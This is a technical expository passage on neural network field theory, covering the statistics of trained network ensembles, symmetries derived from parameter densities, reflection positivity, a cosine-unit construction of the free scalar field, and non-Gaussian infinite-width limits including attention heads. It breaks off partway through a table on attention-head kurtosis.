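$$\phi(x) = \frac{1}{\gamma N}\sum_{i=1}^N a_ib_i\,x,$$

with standard Gaussian $a_i$ and $b_i$, and train it on the single example $x = 1$ with target $y$. Gradient flow changes $a_i$ in proportion to $b_i$ and $b_i$ in proportion to $a_i$. So it multiplies every sum $a_i+b_i$ by a common factor $e^{\tau}$ and every difference $a_i-b_i$ by $e^{-\tau}$, and stops when the output equals $y$. At that point the average of $a_ib_i$ over the units is $\gamma y$. In a wide network, the correlation between the incoming and outgoing weights of a unit is then

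$$\frac{\gamma y}{\sqrt{1+\gamma^2y^2}}.$$

The usual scaling is $\gamma = 1/\sqrt N$. For a target of 1 and a width of 10,000, the correlation is then only 0.01, but 10,000 of these correlations add up to the right output. With $\gamma = 1$, the correlation is 0.71 at any large width. Training then changes each unit substantially, though each unit's weights are still jointly Gaussian in the infinite-width limit.

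At finite width, $\tau$ depends on the initial values of all the weights, so training also makes different units dependent on one another. At infinite width and fixed $\gamma$, $\tau$ has the same value in every draw, so the units stay independent and only the two weights within each unit become correlated.

After training, this network computes $\phi(x) = yx$ in every draw, for any width and any $\gamma$. The variance and fourth cumulant of its output are therefore zero, and its correlators are the same whether training changed the features or barely moved them.

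Partway through training, the outputs vary mostly because some networks learn faster than others. Their speeds differ because their tangent kernels differ from the start. With the usual scaling and $N = 100$, the initial kernel at $x = 1$ has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.2 across networks. If a network starts with output 0 and learns the target 1, its kernel changes by only about 0.01. The mixture of learning speeds makes the outputs non-Gaussian even if we ignore how the kernel changes during training.

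Larger networks also need an approximation for the change in the kernel. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* expands the trained output in powers of the change in the parameters. *Criticality analysis of nuclear binding energy neural networks* (2025) notes that derivatives up to third order are enough for wide networks if the trained parameters stay close to their initial values, which critical initialisation helps to ensure.

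*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* argues that the dependence between units at finite width is useful, because infinitely wide networks in the usual scaling cannot learn representations. It predicts that the best networks will have a small but nonzero ratio $L/N$, large enough for features to change and small enough to keep fluctuations under control. This account is reasonable for the usual scaling, but networks can also learn features at infinite width if $\gamma$ is held fixed. A large excess kurtosis is also possible without any learning, since the untrained linear network has an excess kurtosis of 5.

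### Measurements on trained ensembles

Few people have measured the statistics of trained ensembles directly, because each sample requires a full training run. Hirst and Ramgoolam (2025), in *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks*, trained the same small network on images of handwritten digits, 1,000 times for each of two ways of drawing the initial weights. The network had three hidden layers of ten units and reached an accuracy of about 90%. They studied the $10\times10$ weight matrices, not the outputs, through averages unchanged by relabelling the rows and columns together.

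A model with independent, identically distributed Gaussian weights described these averages well before training but poorly afterward. Hirst and Ramgoolam fitted a 13-parameter Gaussian model, which allows correlations between weights, to the linear and quadratic averages. This model predicted the 39 cubic and quartic averages well throughout training, although wider layers departed from it in specific ways.

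So training made the weights dependent while leaving them roughly Gaussian, much as it does in the linear example with fixed $\gamma$. We can infer little from this about the outputs, which multiply weights from different layers and can be far from Gaussian even when every weight is exactly Gaussian. We can also infer little about which features the networks learned, because a feature may be in the third unit in one run and the seventh in the next, and averaging over runs mixes different features together.

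Ariosto (2025), in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks*, measured the excess kurtosis of trained networks' outputs. A "student" network learned from examples produced by a known "teacher" function, so one could check whether the student's weights had recovered the teacher's rule. The weights recovered the rule only when the student had few parameters relative to the data, and the excess kurtosis was then clearly nonzero. With many parameters, the weights looked random and the excess kurtosis stayed near zero. In between, the excess kurtosis behaved in a complicated way that Ariosto could not explain.

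Ariosto reads this as a link between non-Gaussian outputs and the ability to extract features, but calls the results preliminary. The comparison changes both the features and the amount of data per parameter, so it doesn't show which of them produces the kurtosis. The kurtosis could also arise without any particular feature. Ariosto's thesis connects Bayesian networks to Student's t-processes when the number of training examples grows in proportion to the width. A Student's t-process is a Gaussian process multiplied by a random amplitude that all inputs share, and the untrained linear network has the same form.

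A more direct way to study what networks learn is to change the data. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) discusses experiments with artificial copies of a standard image collection that match the mean and covariance of the real images. Successive versions also match more of the higher cumulants. The results suggest that networks learn the mean and covariance first and the higher cumulants later in training. These cumulants are averages over images, whereas those of a network field theory are averages over networks. A network can therefore learn non-Gaussian structure in its data while the ensemble of its outputs remains Gaussian.

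## 2021: networks built to have the symmetries of a physical field

The statistics of a free field in physics are the same in every place and direction, unlike those of the ReLU network or of Gauss-net at finite width. *Symmetry-via-Duality* (Maiti, Stoner and Halverson, 2021) showed how to find an ensemble's symmetries from its parameter density, even when the action is unknown. Later that year, Halverson used the same idea to design a network whose infinite-width limit is the simplest quantum field theory.

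### Symmetries from the parameter density

An ensemble has a symmetry if some transformation of the inputs or outputs leaves every correlator unchanged, even if the individual networks are not symmetric. In an ensemble with rotational symmetry, rotating the input of one network usually gives a different function, but the ensemble produces that function with the same probability as the original. In an equivariant network, by contrast, rotating the input rotates the output.

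Write $g$ for the transformation, and suppose that it has the same effect on the network as changing the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta' = g\theta$. The transformed correlator is then

$$\int\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{n}\phi_{g\theta}(x_j)\Big)\,P(\theta)\,d\theta = \int\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{n}\phi_{\theta'}(x_j)\Big)\,P(\theta')\,d\theta' = G^{(n)}(x_1,\dots,x_n).$$

The first equality requires $d\theta\,P(\theta) = d\theta'\,P(\theta')$, so the change of parameters must preserve probability. The second holds because $\theta'$ is only the name of the integration variable.

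Maiti and colleagues infer from the symmetry of the correlators that the density on functions is symmetric too, apart from a possible subtlety in defining integrals over functions. The symmetry follows more directly from the fact that if $g\theta$ has the same distribution as $\theta$, then $\phi_{g\theta}$ has the same distribution as $\phi_\theta$. This argument also covers ensembles such as deep linear networks, whose correlators do not determine their distribution.

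A network with $D$ outputs computes $\phi_i(x) = \sum_j W_{ij}\,g_j(x)$, where the $g_j$ are the units of the last hidden layer. Rotating the output vector $\phi$ by a matrix $R$ gives the same result as replacing the weights $W$ with $RW$. If the weights are independent zero-mean Gaussians of equal variance, their density depends only on $\sum_{ij}W_{ij}^2$. Rotations preserve both this sum and volumes in parameter space, so the ensemble is symmetric under rotations of the outputs at any width and for any hidden layers.

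At finite width, independent output weights with any other distribution break the rotation symmetry, because the Gaussian is the only density with independent components that rotations leave unchanged. Suppose a ReLU network has two outputs and its output weights have constant size and random sign. By the formula for one hidden layer, the excess kurtosis of each output is $3/N$. Rotating by 45 degrees gives the output $(\phi_1+\phi_2)/\sqrt2$, whose excess kurtosis is $9/N$. The rotation leaves the two-point functions unchanged, and the full symmetry returns at infinite width.

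Dependent weights, however, can have a perfectly symmetric distribution. Maiti and colleagues give the example $P(W) \propto e^{-T/2\sigma^2 - \lambda T^2}$. The $\lambda$ term makes the weights depend on one another, but the density is still a function of $T$ alone.

They also tested rotations numerically by applying 1,000 random rotations to the estimated two- and four-point functions of networks with three and five outputs. The changes stayed within the expected sampling error. *Anomalies in Neural Network Field Theory* (2026) develops the argument for small continuous changes of the parameters, including ones that are not symmetries, and derives the resulting relations between correlators, called Ward identities.

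### Why cosine units give translation invariance

Each unit in the first layer computes $b\cdot x + c$ from the input $x$. Since $b\cdot(Rx) = (R^Tb)\cdot x$, rotating the input is the same as rotating $b$ the other way. If $b$ has a Gaussian density with equal variances, this rotation leaves the density unchanged, so the distribution of any network with such input weights is rotationally symmetric about the origin.

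Translation symmetry is harder to build in, because moving the input by $\epsilon$ adds $b\cdot\epsilon$ to the offset $c$, and no probability density on the real line stays the same under every shift. A uniform density on a circle does, so Maiti and colleagues proposed an input layer that takes $Wx$ modulo 1, with fixed weights $W$, and adds an offset drawn uniformly from a circle of circumference 1.

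Cosine units do the same job more smoothly, because a cosine doesn't change when its argument moves by $2\pi$. Rotate and shift the input of one cos-net unit:

$$\cos\left(b\cdot(Rx+\epsilon)+c\right) = \cos(b'\cdot x + c'), \qquad b' = R^Tb, \quad c' = c + b\cdot\epsilon.$$

The new frequency $b'$ has the same Gaussian density as $b$. For every value of $b$, the new phase $c'$ is uniform on the circle, so $c'$ is independent of $b'$. Every correlator of cos-net is therefore invariant under translations and rotations at every width, as the exact four-point function showed in one dimension.

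Halverson points out two ways to generalise this. One can multiply each cosine by an amplitude $F(b)$ that depends only on the length of $b$, because rotations do not change that length. One can also add layers on top of the cosines, as long as those layers don't reuse the parameters $b$ and $c$.

### Does symmetry help training?

Training can preserve a symmetry of the parameter density. If $g$ rotates the parameters and the loss is the same for $\theta$ and $g\theta$, rotating the starting point of gradient flow rotates its end point in the same way, so a density that starts symmetric stays symmetric. Maiti and colleagues give the example of a loss that depends only on the length of the output vector. That loss is smallest when the output is zero, so the example illustrates the condition but not a useful task. An ordinary classification loss breaks rotational symmetry because each label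 corresponds to a particular direction in output space.

Breaking the symmetry before training might therefore help. Maiti and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of clothing in ten classes. Their network had one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units and ten outputs. They gave the output weights a mean of $\mu$ for the first $k$ outputs and zero for the rest, which leaves a symmetry under rotations of the other $10-k$ outputs. They varied $k$ from 0 to 10 and $\mu$ from 0 to 0.2 in steps of 0.01. For each combination, they trained 20 networks for 20 epochs with squared-error loss and averaged the best test accuracy of each run.

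Accuracy was highest with full symmetry, at $\mu = 0$ or $k = 0$, and fell significantly as $\mu$ and $k$ grew. The targets in this experiment were "one-hot", with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other nine. A second experiment set $k = 10$ and reversed the labels, using 0 for the correct class and 1 for the others. Accuracy improved as $\mu$ rose to between 0.02 and 0.04, then declined steadily at larger $\mu$.

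The average output before training explains the location of the peak. It is $50\mu$ times the average value of a hidden unit, which was between 0.5 and 1. At $\mu$ between 0.02 and 0.04, the mean output can therefore start at about 1, which is the target for nine of the ten outputs. Maiti and colleagues conclude that breaking the symmetry helps only if it moves the outputs in the right direction and by about the right amount.

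The results may have little to do with symmetry itself. At $\mu = 0.2$, the affected outputs start with a mean between 5 and 10, while the targets are 0 and 1, so part of the 20 epochs of training goes to removing the offset. In the second experiment, the less symmetric networks did better because they started closer to the targets. A cleaner test would break the symmetry without shifting the mean, for example by giving the ten outputs weights with different variances.

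Halverson also considers spontaneous symmetry breaking, in which the ensemble is symmetric but its most probable members aren't. He produces it by drawing one unit's vector of output weights $a$ from a density proportional to $e^{-(a\cdot a - v^2)^2/2\sigma^2}$. All directions are equally likely, but the most probable vectors have length $v$, so each points in a particular direction.

This definition has a problem, because the most probable parameters depend on how one writes the network. For example, the density of a single standard Gaussian weight $a$ peaks at the symmetric value 0. If we write $a = s^3$ and treat $s$ as the parameter, the ensemble is the same, but the density of $s$ peaks where $a = \pm0.82$, so the symmetry under $a \to -a$ now appears to be spontaneously broken.

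### The Osterwalder–Schrader axioms

A random field needs more than translation and rotation invariance to define a quantum theory. One must also pick a coordinate $\tau$, treat it as imaginary time, and continue the correlators to real time. In the 1970s Konrad Osterwalder and Robert Schrader found conditions under which this works. Their conditions refer only to correlators, so they suit networks whose action is unknown. Demirtas and colleagues list four such conditions.

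Euclidean invariance requires that, for every rotation $R$ and shift $\epsilon$,

$$G^{(n)}(Rx_1+\epsilon,\dots,Rx_n+\epsilon) = G^{(n)}(x_1,\dots,x_n).$$

After the continuation, this becomes the symmetry of special relativity.

Permutation symmetry requires that a correlator not depend on the order of its points, for example $G^{(2)}(x,y) = G^{(2)}(y,x)$. Any network with a single real output satisfies this automatically, because real numbers can be multiplied in any order.

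Cluster decomposition requires distant groups of points to become independent. If one moves some but not all of the points by a vector $s$, the connected correlator must vanish as $s$ grows:

$$\lim_{|s|\to\infty}G_c^{(n)}(x_1,\dots,x_p,\,x_{p+1}+s,\dots,x_n+s) = 0.$$

Reflection positivity is the condition that gives non-negative probabilities. Let $\Theta$ reverse the sign of $\tau$, and let $A$ be any quantity built from the field at points with $\tau > 0$. Then

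$$\mathbb{E}\left[\overline{\Theta A}\;A\right] \ge 0,$$

where $\Theta A$ is the same quantity built from the reflected points and the bar means complex conjugation. In the quantum theory, each $A$ corresponds to a state and this average is the state's squared length. Quantum probabilities are ratios of such numbers, so a negative one would make no sense.

The theorem also needs technical conditions on how singular the correlators are and how fast they grow with $n$. Osterwalder and Schrader added the growth condition in 1975 to repair an error in their first proof.

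For a Gaussian field of mean zero, reflection positivity is a condition on the kernel alone. Take points that differ only in $\tau$, and write $K(t)$ for the kernel at separation $t$. A point at $\tau_a$ and the reflection of a point at $\tau_b$ are $\tau_a+\tau_b$ apart, so the condition becomes

$$\sum_{a,b}c_a c_b\,K(\tau_a+\tau_b) \ge 0$$

for all real coefficients $c_a$ and all positive times. With two points, it implies

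$$K(2\tau_1)\,K(2\tau_2) \ge K(\tau_1+\tau_2)^2.$$

Where $K$ is positive, its logarithm therefore cannot curve downwards. The kernel $e^{-t}$ passes, because its logarithm is a straight line and the sum over $a$ and $b$ is a perfect square. Cos-net's kernel, proportional to $e^{-t^2/2}$, fails for any two different times. For example, with times 0.5 and 1.5 and coefficients 1 and −5, the sum is $0.607 - 1.353 + 0.278 = -0.47$. So cos-net has all the spatial symmetries of a quantum field but does not correspond to a quantum theory, even at infinite width.

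A weaker version of the condition can miss this failure. Halverson's 2026 lectures give the condition as $G^{(2n)}(x_1,\dots,x_n,\Theta x_1,\dots,\Theta x_n) \ge 0$ and note that this form is necessary but not sufficient. Cos-net's infinite-width limit satisfies it for every $n$, because its kernel is positive everywhere and, by Wick's rule, each correlator is a sum of products of kernels.

### The free scalar field

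The free scalar of mass $m$ describes spinless particles that do not interact. As a Euclidean field, it is Gaussian with the spectrum $\tilde K(p) = 1/(p^2+m^2)$, where the spectrum is the Fourier transform of the kernel. Halverson obtains it from cosine units by choosing their amplitudes and frequencies:

$$\phi(x) = \sum_{i=1}^N \frac{a_i}{\sqrt{b_i^2+m^2}}\cos(b_i\cdot x + c_i).$$

The output weights $a_i$ have mean zero and variance $\sigma_a^2/N$, and the phases are uniform as before. The frequencies $b_i$ are uniform in a $d$-dimensional ball of radius $\Lambda$ and volume $V_\Lambda$.

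Averaging over the phase works as it did for one cosine unit and gives

$$K(x,y) = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_b\left[\frac{\cos\left(b\cdot(x-y)\right)}{b^2+m^2}\right] = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{2V_\Lambda}\int_{|b|<\Lambda}d^db\;\frac{e^{ib\cdot(x-y)}}{b^2+m^2}.$$

The cosine can become an exponential because $b$ and $-b$ contribute equally. The integral is now an inverse Fourier transform with $b$ in the role of momentum, so one can read off the spectrum:

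$$\tilde K(p) = \frac{(2\pi)^d\sigma_a^2}{2V_\Lambda}\,\frac{1}{p^2+m^2}\quad\text{for } |p|<\Lambda,$$

and zero above. Setting $\sigma_a^2 = 2V_\Lambda/(2\pi)^d$ makes the prefactor 1. The spectrum is then exactly that of the free scalar up to the cutoff, at any width. Only the Gaussian statistics need $N\to\infty$.

The same calculation works for any amplitude $F(b)$ and frequency density $P(b)$ that depend only on the length of $b$. The spectrum is proportional to $P(p)F(p)^2$, so one can choose the spectrum by choosing $F$ and $P$. In one dimension, for example, a constant $F$ and a Cauchy density $P$ of scale $m$ give the kernel $\frac{\sigma_a^2}{2}e^{-m|x-y|}$, which has the free scalar's spectrum (up to a constant) without a cutoff.

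The reciprocal of the free scalar's spectrum is the polynomial $p^2+m^2$, so the action is local once the cutoff is gone. Differentiating $e^{ip\cdot x}$ twice gives a factor $-p^2$, so $p^2$ corresponds to $-\nabla^2$, and

$$S[\phi] = \frac12\int d^dx\;\phi(x)\left(-\nabla^2+m^2\right)\phi(x).$$

Demirtas and colleagues write $\nabla^2+m^2$ in their introduction. With that sign on $\nabla^2$, the action would be negative for waves with $|p|>m$, and $e^{-S}$ would increase with their amplitude.

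To check reflection positivity without a cutoff, Halverson splits the momentum into a component $p_0$ along $\tau$ and the remaining components $\mathbf p$, then integrates over $p_0$:

$$\int\frac{dp_0}{2\pi}\,\frac{e^{ip_0(\tau_x+\tau_y)}}{p_0^2+\mu^2} = \frac{e^{-\mu\tau_x}\,e^{-\mu\tau_y}}{2\mu}, \qquad \mu = \sqrt{\mathbf p^2+m^2}.$$

The right-hand side is a product of one factor for $x$ and the same factor for $y$. For each $\mathbf p$, the expression in the reflection-positivity condition is therefore an absolute value squared divided by $2\mu$, where $\mu$ is the energy of a relativistic particle with mass $m$ and momentum $\mathbf p$. This cannot be negative, so the condition holds. Cluster decomposition also holds, because the kernel decays exponentially with distance and a Gaussian field has no higher connected correlators.

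Cluster decomposition fails at any finite width because the connected four-point function of cosine units does not vanish at large distances. At any finite cutoff, the kernel is smooth and peaks at zero separation. Its logarithm therefore curves downwards there, so the two-point test fails for nearby points even at infinite width. Harvey (2026) proved a more general version of this obstruction in *What Neural Network Field Theory Can and Cannot Realise on a Computer*.

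Removing the cutoff also has a cost that depends on the dimension. With $m = 1$, the variance of the field at a point is:

| Input dimensions | Cutoff 10 | Cutoff 100 | No cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.468 | 0.497 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.73 | infinite |
| 3 | 0.43 | 4.99 | infinite |

In two or more dimensions, the limiting field has no definite value at a point, but its averages over small regions are ordinary random numbers. Its correlators at separate points remain finite.

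The free scalar is an easier case because it is Gaussian, so only its two-point function has to be checked. In an interacting theory, reflection positivity and cluster decomposition also constrain all the higher correlators. Demirtas and colleagues later built $\phi^4$ theory on this architecture. However, Halverson's 2026 lectures still describe finding systematic ways to satisfy the two conditions as an open problem beyond quantum mechanics (field theory in one dimension).

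## 2020 to 2026: dependence that survives at infinite width

The free scalar needs infinitely many units to become Gaussian, but an interacting field must stay non-Gaussian. Finite width provides interactions but also restricts the functions, because a network with $N$ cosine units can only produce sums of $N$ cosines. Demirtas and colleagues therefore argue that exact matches with the interacting theories of physics are most natural at infinite width. Halverson had pointed out in 2021 that interactions can also come from dependence between units. Depth creates such dependence, but it fades as the layers widen, so an infinitely wide network needs another kind of dependence to produce interactions.

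### One random scale shared by every unit

In the simplest case, $\phi = sZ$, where $Z$ is Gaussian with mean zero and unit variance, and $s$ is an independent random scale. Since $\mathbb{E}[Z^4] = 3$,

$$\kappa_2 = \mathbb{E}[s^2], \qquad \kappa_4 = 3\,\mathbb{E}[s^4] - 3\,\mathbb{E}[s^2]^2 = 3\,\mathrm{Var}(s^2).$$

Neither formula depends on the width. If $s^2$ is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the variance is 1 and the fourth cumulant is 0.75. The output is then as non-Gaussian as that of a ReLU network with 20 hidden units, but adding units doesn't make it more Gaussian. If $Z$ is itself the output of a finite network with excess kurtosis $\gamma/N$, the fourth cumulant gains a term $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[s^4]/N$, and only this term shrinks as the network widens.

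Statisticians call $\phi$ a scale mixture of Gaussians. A network produces one when all its output weights share a random standard deviation, a case Williams avoided in the 1990s by fixing the variance. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2021), in *Scale Mixtures of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, proved that the infinite-width limit is such a mixture for every architecture Yang's theorem covers. If $1/s^2$ follows a gamma distribution with shape $a$, the limit is a Student's t-process with $2a$ degrees of freedom. Its excess kurtosis is $3/(a-2)$ for $a > 2$. For $a$ between 1 and 2, the kernel is finite but the four-point function at a single input is infinite.

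Training by gradient descent on the squared error leaves the distribution of $s$ unchanged. Every draw of the network fits the training targets whatever its scale, and $s$ only sets how much the trained networks differ on other inputs. Bayesian inference would instead use the training data to update the distribution of $s$, so it is not equivalent to training the last layer here, although it is for an ordinary Gaussian process.

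For a whole field, let $\bar K$ be the kernel of $Z$. The connected four-point function of $\phi$ is

$$G_c^{(4)} = \mathrm{Var}(s^2)\left(\bar K_{12}\bar K_{34} + \bar K_{13}\bar K_{24} + \bar K_{14}\bar K_{23}\right).$$

As with the single cosine unit, all points share one random amplitude, so distant regions stay dependent. If $\bar K$ is translation-invariant, the first product doesn't change when $x_3$ and $x_4$ move far away together, so the field violates cluster decomposition.

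### Hidden units coupled to a common variable

Demirtas and colleagues put the dependence in the hidden units. Their output is

$$\phi = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^N a_i h_i,$$

where the output weights $a_i$ are independent standard Gaussians. With probability $1-\alpha$, the hidden units $h_i$ are independent standard Gaussians too. With probability $\alpha$, they are $h_i = H + \varepsilon_i$, where the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent standard Gaussians and all units share the same standard Gaussian $H$.

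We can get the cumulants from the random variance that the hidden units give the output. For fixed $h_i$, the output is Gaussian with variance

$$S = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N h_i^2.$$

As with the random scale, $\kappa_2 = \mathbb{E}[S]$ and $\kappa_4 = 3\,\mathrm{Var}(S)$. For independent units, $S$ has mean 1 and second moment $1+2/N$. For coupled units, the mean is 2. The average of $h_i^2h_j^2$ is 6 for two different units and 12 for the same unit, so the second moment is $6+6/N$. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

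$$\kappa_2 = 1+\alpha, \qquad \kappa_4 = 9\alpha - 3\alpha^2 + \frac{6+12\alpha}{N}.$$

Demirtas and colleagues report these formulas, but the density printed in their paper belongs to a slightly different model. It multiplies the coupling between $h_i$ and $H$ by the original independent density of the $h_i$ instead of replacing that density with the coupling. The extra factor would pull $H$ towards zero as $N$ grows, and the coupling would disappear.

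| Mixing weight α | Variance | Fourth cumulant, N = 100 | Fourth cumulant, N infinite | Excess kurtosis, N infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 4.45 | 4.32 | 1.69 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 6.18 | 6.00 | 1.50 |

At infinite width, $S$ is exactly 1 without the coupling and $1+H^2$ with it, so the distribution is again a scale mixture. The excess kurtosis peaks at $\alpha = 0.6$ because networks then differ both in $H$ and in whether they have a common variable.

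A small $\alpha$ doesn't make the higher cumulants negligible. At infinite width, the generating function is

$$Z(J) = e^{J^2/2}\left[1-\alpha+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1-J^2}}\right],$$

and expanding its logarithm gives $\kappa_6 = 225\alpha - 135\alpha^2 + 30\alpha^3$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the sixth cumulant is 21.2 and accounts for 38% of the sixth moment, compared with 26% for the part that comes from the fourth cumulant. In the $1/N$ expansion, the fourth cumulant is of order $1/N$ and the sixth of order $1/N^2$, which justified keeping only a $\phi^4$ term in the action. Here every even cumulant beyond the second starts at order $\alpha$, so a $\phi^4$ term alone would be a poor approximation however small $\alpha$ is.

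### Expanding in the strength of the dependence

The same idea works for any family of joint densities $p(h;\alpha)$ of the units that factorises at $\alpha = 0$. Demirtas and colleagues expand the density in powers of $\alpha$ and write each derivative as the density times a factor:

$$Z[J] = \mathbb{E}_0\left[e^{\int J\phi}\right] + \sum_{k=1}^\infty\frac{\alpha^k}{k!}\,\mathbb{E}_0\left[e^{\int J\phi}\,\mathcal{P}_k\right], \qquad \mathcal{P}_k = \frac1p\,\frac{\partial^kp}{\partial\alpha^k}\bigg|_{\alpha=0}.$$

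Here $\mathbb{E}_0$ averages over networks with independent units, and the logarithm of $Z$ gives the connected correlators. To first order in $\alpha$, each correlator changes by $\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_0[\phi(x_1)\cdots\phi(x_n)\,\mathcal{P}_1]$, where $\mathcal{P}_1$ is the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to $\alpha$. To get each higher factor, we multiply the previous factor by $\mathcal{P}_1$ and add the previous factor's derivative with respect to $\alpha$. We set $\alpha$ to zero only after computing the factors.

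One can evaluate the formula numerically by drawing independent networks and weighting each by $\mathcal{P}_1$. In the example above, $\mathcal{P}_1$ is the ratio of the coupled density to the independent one, minus 1. Its variance is infinite at every width, because the independent density almost never produces hidden units that are all large with the same sign. The expansion is exact in this example because the moments are linear in $\alpha$, but sampling is a very unreliable way to evaluate it.

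The expansion says nothing about how strongly the units may depend on one another as $N$ grows. If the correction to the $r$-th cumulant scales as $\alpha N^{a_r}$, it disappears at infinite width for negative $a_r$ and diverges for positive $a_r$. Write $X_i$ for the contribution of unit $i$ at one input. For identically distributed contributions with mean zero,

$$\kappa_2 = \mathrm{Var}(X_1) + (N-1)\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_1,X_2).$$

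Even a correlation of 0.01 between contributions therefore multiplies the variance by about 100 at width 10,000. In the $\alpha$ example, the contributions $X_i = a_ih_i$ are uncorrelated because the signs of the $a_i$ are independent. These signs remove every joint cumulant in which some unit appears an odd number of times. What remains is

$$\kappa_4 = \frac{\kappa_4(X_1)}{N} + 3\left(1-\frac1N\right)\mathrm{Cov}(X_1^2,X_2^2).$$

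So contributions with independent signs and dependent sizes have a finite, non-Gaussian limit. In the example, the covariance is $3\alpha-\alpha^2$, which again gives the limiting value of $\kappa_4$.

### Correlated frequencies in the cosine network

Demirtas and colleagues also apply the expansion to the cosine network. They keep its uniform phases and couple the frequencies, by multiplying their Gaussian density by

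$$\exp\left[-\alpha\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N|b_i|^2\right)^2\right].$$

The correlators remain invariant under translations and rotations, because the phases are still uniform and the new factor depends only on the lengths of the frequencies. But the coupling changes the two-point function only at order $\alpha/N$ and the four-point function at order $\alpha/N^2$, so the network still becomes Gaussian at infinite width.

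The reason is that the average in the bracket hardly varies between wide networks, so the factor is almost the same for all of them. In one dimension, its main effect is to reduce the variance of each frequency from $\sigma_b^2$ to about $\sigma_b^2(1-4\alpha\sigma_b^4/N)$. (The main text and the appendix of the paper give different corrections to the two-point function. Neither can be fully right, since both change the variance at a single point, where the average of $\cos^2$ over the phase is ½ for any frequency.)

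Making $\alpha$ grow in proportion to $N$ wouldn't produce interactions either, because the average would settle at a lower value and the limit would be a Gaussian process with a different kernel. For a non-Gaussian limit, the average has to stay random. One way to keep it random is to draw the frequency scale $\sigma_b$ once per network and use it for all units. Suppose $\sigma_b^2$ is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability and $\mathbb{E}[a^2] = 1$. At infinite width, the output at any one point is then exactly Gaussian, with variance ½. But with two points at $x$ and two at $y$, where $x$ and $y$ are a distance 1 apart, the connected four-point function is 0.012, twice the variance of $K(x,y)$ between networks.

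These non-Gaussian limits are all mixtures of Gaussian processes. By a theorem that goes back to Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s, if reordering an infinite sequence of units doesn't change their joint distribution, the units are independent and identically distributed given some shared random quantity. If their contributions have mean zero and finite variance conditional on it, the central limit theorem applies for each value of that quantity. Its random value makes the kernel random, and the fourth cumulant at a single input is three times the variance of $K(x,x)$, so it can't be negative.

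An infinitely wide network with lighter tails than a Gaussian therefore needs a different kind of dependence, in which the joint density of the first few units changes with the total number of units. Networks designed to have a $\phi^4$ action use this kind of dependence.

### Units of unequal size

Der and Lee's binary example showed that independent units can also have a non-Gaussian limit if a few of them dominate the sum. In an appendix, Demirtas and colleagues multiply the contribution of unit $j$ by $e^{-j^2/\sigma^2}$, with $j$ running from $-N$ to $N$ and no further rescaling. As $N\to\infty$, the sums of the squares and fourth powers of these factors approach $\sigma\sqrt{\pi/2}$ and $\sigma\sqrt\pi/2$. For Gaussian output weights, the excess kurtosis at one input becomes

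$$\frac{3k_g-3}{\sqrt\pi\,\sigma},$$

where $k_g$ is the kurtosis of a hidden unit. This is the value for a network of $\sqrt\pi\,\sigma$ equal units. With $\sigma = 10$, the infinite network is as non-Gaussian as an ordinary one of width 18.

*Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2022) gives each hidden unit a random variance shared by all its outgoing weights, which makes the units unequal and the weights dependent. As width grows, the network converges to an ordinary Gaussian process if every unit's share of the total variance vanishes, and to a mixture of Gaussian processes if some units keep a non-negligible share.

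For instance, let each unit have variance 1 with probability $c/N$ and variance 0 otherwise. On average $c$ units are active at any width, and the excess kurtosis of an output tends to $3k_g/c$ as the width grows. With ReLU units and $c = 20$, this limit is 0.9. The network's outputs also stay dependent on one another, because they use the same active units. The paper links this regime to compressible networks, in which one can remove most units with little effect.

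### Why an attention head stays random

The examples so far put the dependence in by hand. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, it arises from how the network works. A transformer turns its input into a sequence of vectors called tokens, such as one per word, and its attention heads mix information between them.

Take $s$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_s$. A head multiplies each token by three random matrices to produce a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each with $n$ coordinates. It then computes

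$$p_{ij} = \frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt n}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{p_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{p_{il}}}, \qquad y_i = \sum_{j=1}^s A_{ij}v_j.$$

The softmax function turns the scores $p_{ij}$ into attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to 1 for each $i$. The output $y_i$ is the average of the values, weighted by $A_{ij}$.

All $n$ coordinates of $y_i$ use the same attention weights. A score is a sum of $n$ products divided by $\sqrt n$, so by the central limit theorem it stays random as $n$ grows. The number of scores, $s^2$, stays fixed, so widening the head does not average them out.

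*Infinite attention* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) showed why the usual proofs of the Gaussian limit fail for a single attention head. Those proofs require either that different coordinates become independent or that the covariance within each draw approaches a fixed matrix, and neither happens with a single head. In simulations at width 1,000, the output of one head was visibly non-Gaussian, while the output of a layer with 100 heads closely followed a Gaussian curve.

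Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025), in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*, found the exact limit for any fixed number of heads. Write $K_{ij}$ for the covariance between tokens $i$ and $j$. With weight variances scaled to 1, the scores of a head become jointly Gaussian, and the covariance of $p_{ij}$ and $p_{kl}$ is $K_{ik}K_{jl}$. The values also become Gaussian and independent of the scores. For fixed scores, a coordinate of the output is therefore Gaussian with variance

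$$V_i = \sum_{j,l}A_{ij}A_{il}K_{jl}.$$

Averaging over the scores gives a mixture of Gaussians, with excess kurtosis $3\,\mathrm{Var}(V_i)/\mathbb{E}[V_i]^2$.

With only two tokens, we can work out how large this is. Let both have unit variance, and let $c$ be the correlation between them. Then

$$V = \frac12\left[(1+c)+(1-c)\tanh^2u\right],$$

where $u$ is half the difference between the two scores, a Gaussian number with variance $(1-c)/2$. The excess kurtosis depends strongly on the input:

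| Tokens | Correlation c | Excess kurtosis of one infinitely wide head |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 0 |
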